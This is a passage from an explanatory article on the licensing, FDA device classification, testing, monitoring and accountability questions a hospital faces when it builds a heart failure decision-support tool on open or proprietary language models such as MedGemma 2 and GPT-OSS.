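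Under the terms, a hospital can also lose the right to use a model it has already downloaded. Google can end the agreement if the hospital breaks it, or if Google reasonably concludes that a regulator may see Google as the manufacturer because of what the hospital is doing. The hospital must then delete every copy, including versions it has retrained. Google would have no obvious way to switch off a model on an offline server, but a hospital that kept using it would be in breach.

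### Testing and monitoring the tool

The hospital first has to decide what counts as good enough. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) criticizes an FDA discussion paper from August for neglecting this step. The FDA's paper covers many ways to test tools based on generative AI (software that writes text or makes images) but doesn't explain how makers should set the standards the tools have to meet.

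The test methods in the paper are still a useful guide for a hospital. It could first run the tool on questions from past patients. The next stage could be shadow deployment, in which the tool answers current questions without affecting care, and doctors compare its answers with what they would have advised. After launch, doctors could review a sample of answers and repeat the original tests at intervals. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't suggest a prospective trial for every such device.

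Reviewing samples takes a lot of doctors' time. Suppose the tool makes a severe error in 8.7% of cases, the rate for the best model in the NOHARM study, and doctors review 100 answers a month. The margin of error on the monthly rate is

1.96 × √(0.087 × 0.913/100) = 5.5 percentage points

so the true rate could rise to 13% without anyone noticing. A margin of 2 points would require about 760 answers a month. At five minutes each (an invented figure), that is more than 60 hours of work. A small hospital probably couldn't manage this alone, though several hospitals that run the same tool with the same weights could share the work.

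The legal duty to report harm depends on whether the tool is a medical device. US law requires device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. These duties don't cover software that isn't a device, so a hospital using such software would need its own way for staff to report bad answers, and someone with the authority to switch the tool off.

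### When the FDA treats a tool as a device

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as the trace from an ECG.
2. It works from medical information, such as lab results, doctors' notes and guidelines.
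3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The heart failure tool could meet all four criteria. The FDA gives a similar example of software that lists heart failure treatments according to disease stage and clinical guidelines. But small changes can turn such a tool into a device, as these examples from the guidance show. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for the tools in the left column, even though each gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

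| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarizes a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyzes the scan itself |
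| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

The first criterion matters for MedGemma 2, which Google trained on scans and heart tracings (ECGs) as well as text. If a hospital used the model to read an ECG, it would be a device, but it might not be one if it read only the cardiologist's written report. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the FDA treats a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream is a device.

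A language model is hard to classify by purpose because it will attempt almost any question. A doctor could use the heart failure tool to ask about a patient who has collapsed. The FDA doesn't consider the fourth criterion met when software is intended for urgent decisions, since the doctor has little time to check the advice and is more likely to follow it blindly. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists uncertainty about the limits of a tool's intended use among the risks in the FDA's discussion paper. The hospital could label the tool as unsuitable for emergencies, have it refuse such questions and check the logs for them. It isn't clear how much of this the FDA would expect.

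Under the fourth criterion, the FDA also recommends that the maker describe, in plain language, how it developed and tested the software, what data it relied on and what clinical studies found. This applies whether or not the software is proprietary. A hospital can explain how it built its own tool, but even with open weights, it can only repeat what Google or OpenAI has published about the underlying model. The maker of a fully open model can give a more complete account of the training data.

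The tool should also show the guideline passage it used and point out any missing patient information. The model's own explanation is a weaker basis for review because it can be wrong even when the answer is right, as PMC-LLaMA's explanations were. The guidance isn't binding, and a maker can meet the legal criteria in other ways.

Opening the same tool to patients would change its status. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA leaves some low-risk products alone under other policies. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users wellness advice. Dexcom said the feature didn't need a submission to the FDA before release.

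The January guidance covers which software is a device but not which requirements then apply. A hospital that builds a device for its own doctors would therefore need legal advice on whether it has all the duties of a manufacturer. Hospitals outside the US work under different laws, which in the EU include both device rules and the AI Act.

### The same tool on a proprietary model

If the hospital builds the tool on a GPT model through OpenAI's service, it still chooses the purpose, writes the instructions and connects the patient records, so it has to test the result. The agreement that HIPAA requires covers the handling of patient data and doesn't guarantee correct answers.

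The hospital also has less control over changes. Hall Render points out that an outside company's model can affect when a tool refuses a request, how it formats an answer and which version is running, and that the tool's maker may have little access to information about that model. The hospital should ask for advance notice of changes and repeat its tests after each one. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked for ideas on contracts and technical controls to help device makers detect and respond to such updates.

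If the hospital buys a finished product instead, the vendor chooses the purpose. If the product is a medical device, the vendor must show the FDA that it is safe and effective, even when it is built on a free model like MedGemma 2.

| Task | Hospital builds on an open model | Hospital builds on a proprietary model | Hospital buys a finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the tool is for | Hospital | Hospital | Vendor |
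| Test the finished tool | Hospital | Hospital | Vendor, and hospital on its own patients |
| Control changes to the model | Hospital | Model's owner | Vendor, or the owner of the model it uses |
| Give the FDA evidence, if the tool is a device | Hospital, if it counts as the manufacturer | Hospital, if it counts as the manufacturer | Vendor |

### What other licences allow

Google's health terms are stricter than many open-model licences. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications* summarizes them as ruling out direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval. The terms themselves require users to seek approval "when applicable", so the hospital has to work out whether its tool needs any. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) separately lists banned uses, and Google can change it at any time.

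The restrictions also cover more than the original file. If the hospital lets neighbouring clinics use its tool over the internet, Google counts that as distribution, so the hospital must give the clinics a copy of the terms and bind them to the restrictions. The terms also cover a new model trained to imitate MedGemma's answers, but not the answers themselves.

A hospital has to follow device law whichever licence a model has. OpenAI released GPT-OSS under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no special rules for medical use. Apache 2.0 excludes warranties, but it doesn't make an ordinary user cover the developer's legal costs when a patient is injured. Google uses the same licence for the code that goes with its health models. Meta's rules for Llama 3 ban the unlicensed practice of medicine, which shouldn't stop a licensed doctor from using the model.

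Developers have built on Google's models despite the stricter terms. Google's *Real-world clinical applications* lists an offline version of MedGemma for health workers in rural Uganda, an eye care project in India and a tool for questions about national guidelines. In Taiwan, Chang Gung Memorial Hospital has studied MedGemma on medical literature and questions in Chinese, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Google Expands MedGemma Collection With Multimodal Health AI Models for Open Development*. Google chose which projects to list, so its list is evidence of interest in the model, but not of safe or useful results.

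### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's discussion paper could eventually lead to clearer duties, but it doesn't change them for now. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as a request for feedback, with no draft rules or guidance. Covington says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later.

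The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. One is how much the software does by itself, from giving information to acting without supervision. The other is how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. A tool that lists reading material on high cholesterol would be low on both, and software that changes insulin doses by itself would be high on both. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't specified how much testing each level of risk would require, or how the levels match the three existing classes of device.

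The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the model alone. But it may let developers of general models voluntarily submit information about them in "master files". A device maker could refer to such a file, with the developer's permission, without seeing the developer's secrets. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that submitting a file wouldn't mean the model was approved, and that the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. This might suit Google, since its terms show how much it wants to avoid being the manufacturer. A university group that publishes an open model may not have the staff to prepare such a file.

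The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that the monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. Lenz is sceptical because, in her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to accept this trade-off for other devices, even though its guidance allows it.

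The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on October 19, the last day for comments, as reported in AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

### Does a vendor bring accountability?

Supporters of proprietary products argue that a hospital needs a company it can hold responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because they believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

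These groups have an interest in moving responsibility away from their members, but they are partly right. A vendor knows how it built its product and hears about problems from many customers. A small clinic that downloads a model has neither advantage. But the vendor doesn't know each hospital's patients and rules. In the Bonn study, models often treated routine scan requests as urgent. A hospital would have to test for this kind of error against its own definition of urgent.

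A vendor is accountable only for what the law or the contract covers. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a way that the FDA regulates. If so, a hospital that buys a generative product today is protected mainly by its contract. It should find out who pays if the product injures a patient, whether the vendor must report known errors, and how much notice the vendor gives before changing the model. If the vendor accepts none of these duties, the hospital still gains convenience but has little way to hold the vendor accountable.

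### Do open weights allow a real audit?

The opposing argument is that outsiders can check an open model without relying on the company that made it. Through such checks, Jeong and colleagues found that medical training often hadn't helped, and Li and colleagues found that PMC-LLaMA could repeat its training questions. The models' developers hadn't published either finding.

Many useful safety tests, such as sending a model the dangerous requests in MedHarm, also work on proprietary models. But an auditor needs the weights to retrain a copy and look for the cause of a fault. To search the training data, the auditor needs a fully open model, which MedGemma is not.

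Nobody has to audit a model just because its weights are public. Even if someone does, the audit can't replace a test of the hospital's tool, which adds its own instructions, search software and patient records. If a researcher finds a fault, each hospital has to learn of it, install any corrected version and test its tool again. A hospital that chooses an open model for its transparency should therefore name the person who will do this work and set aside time for it.
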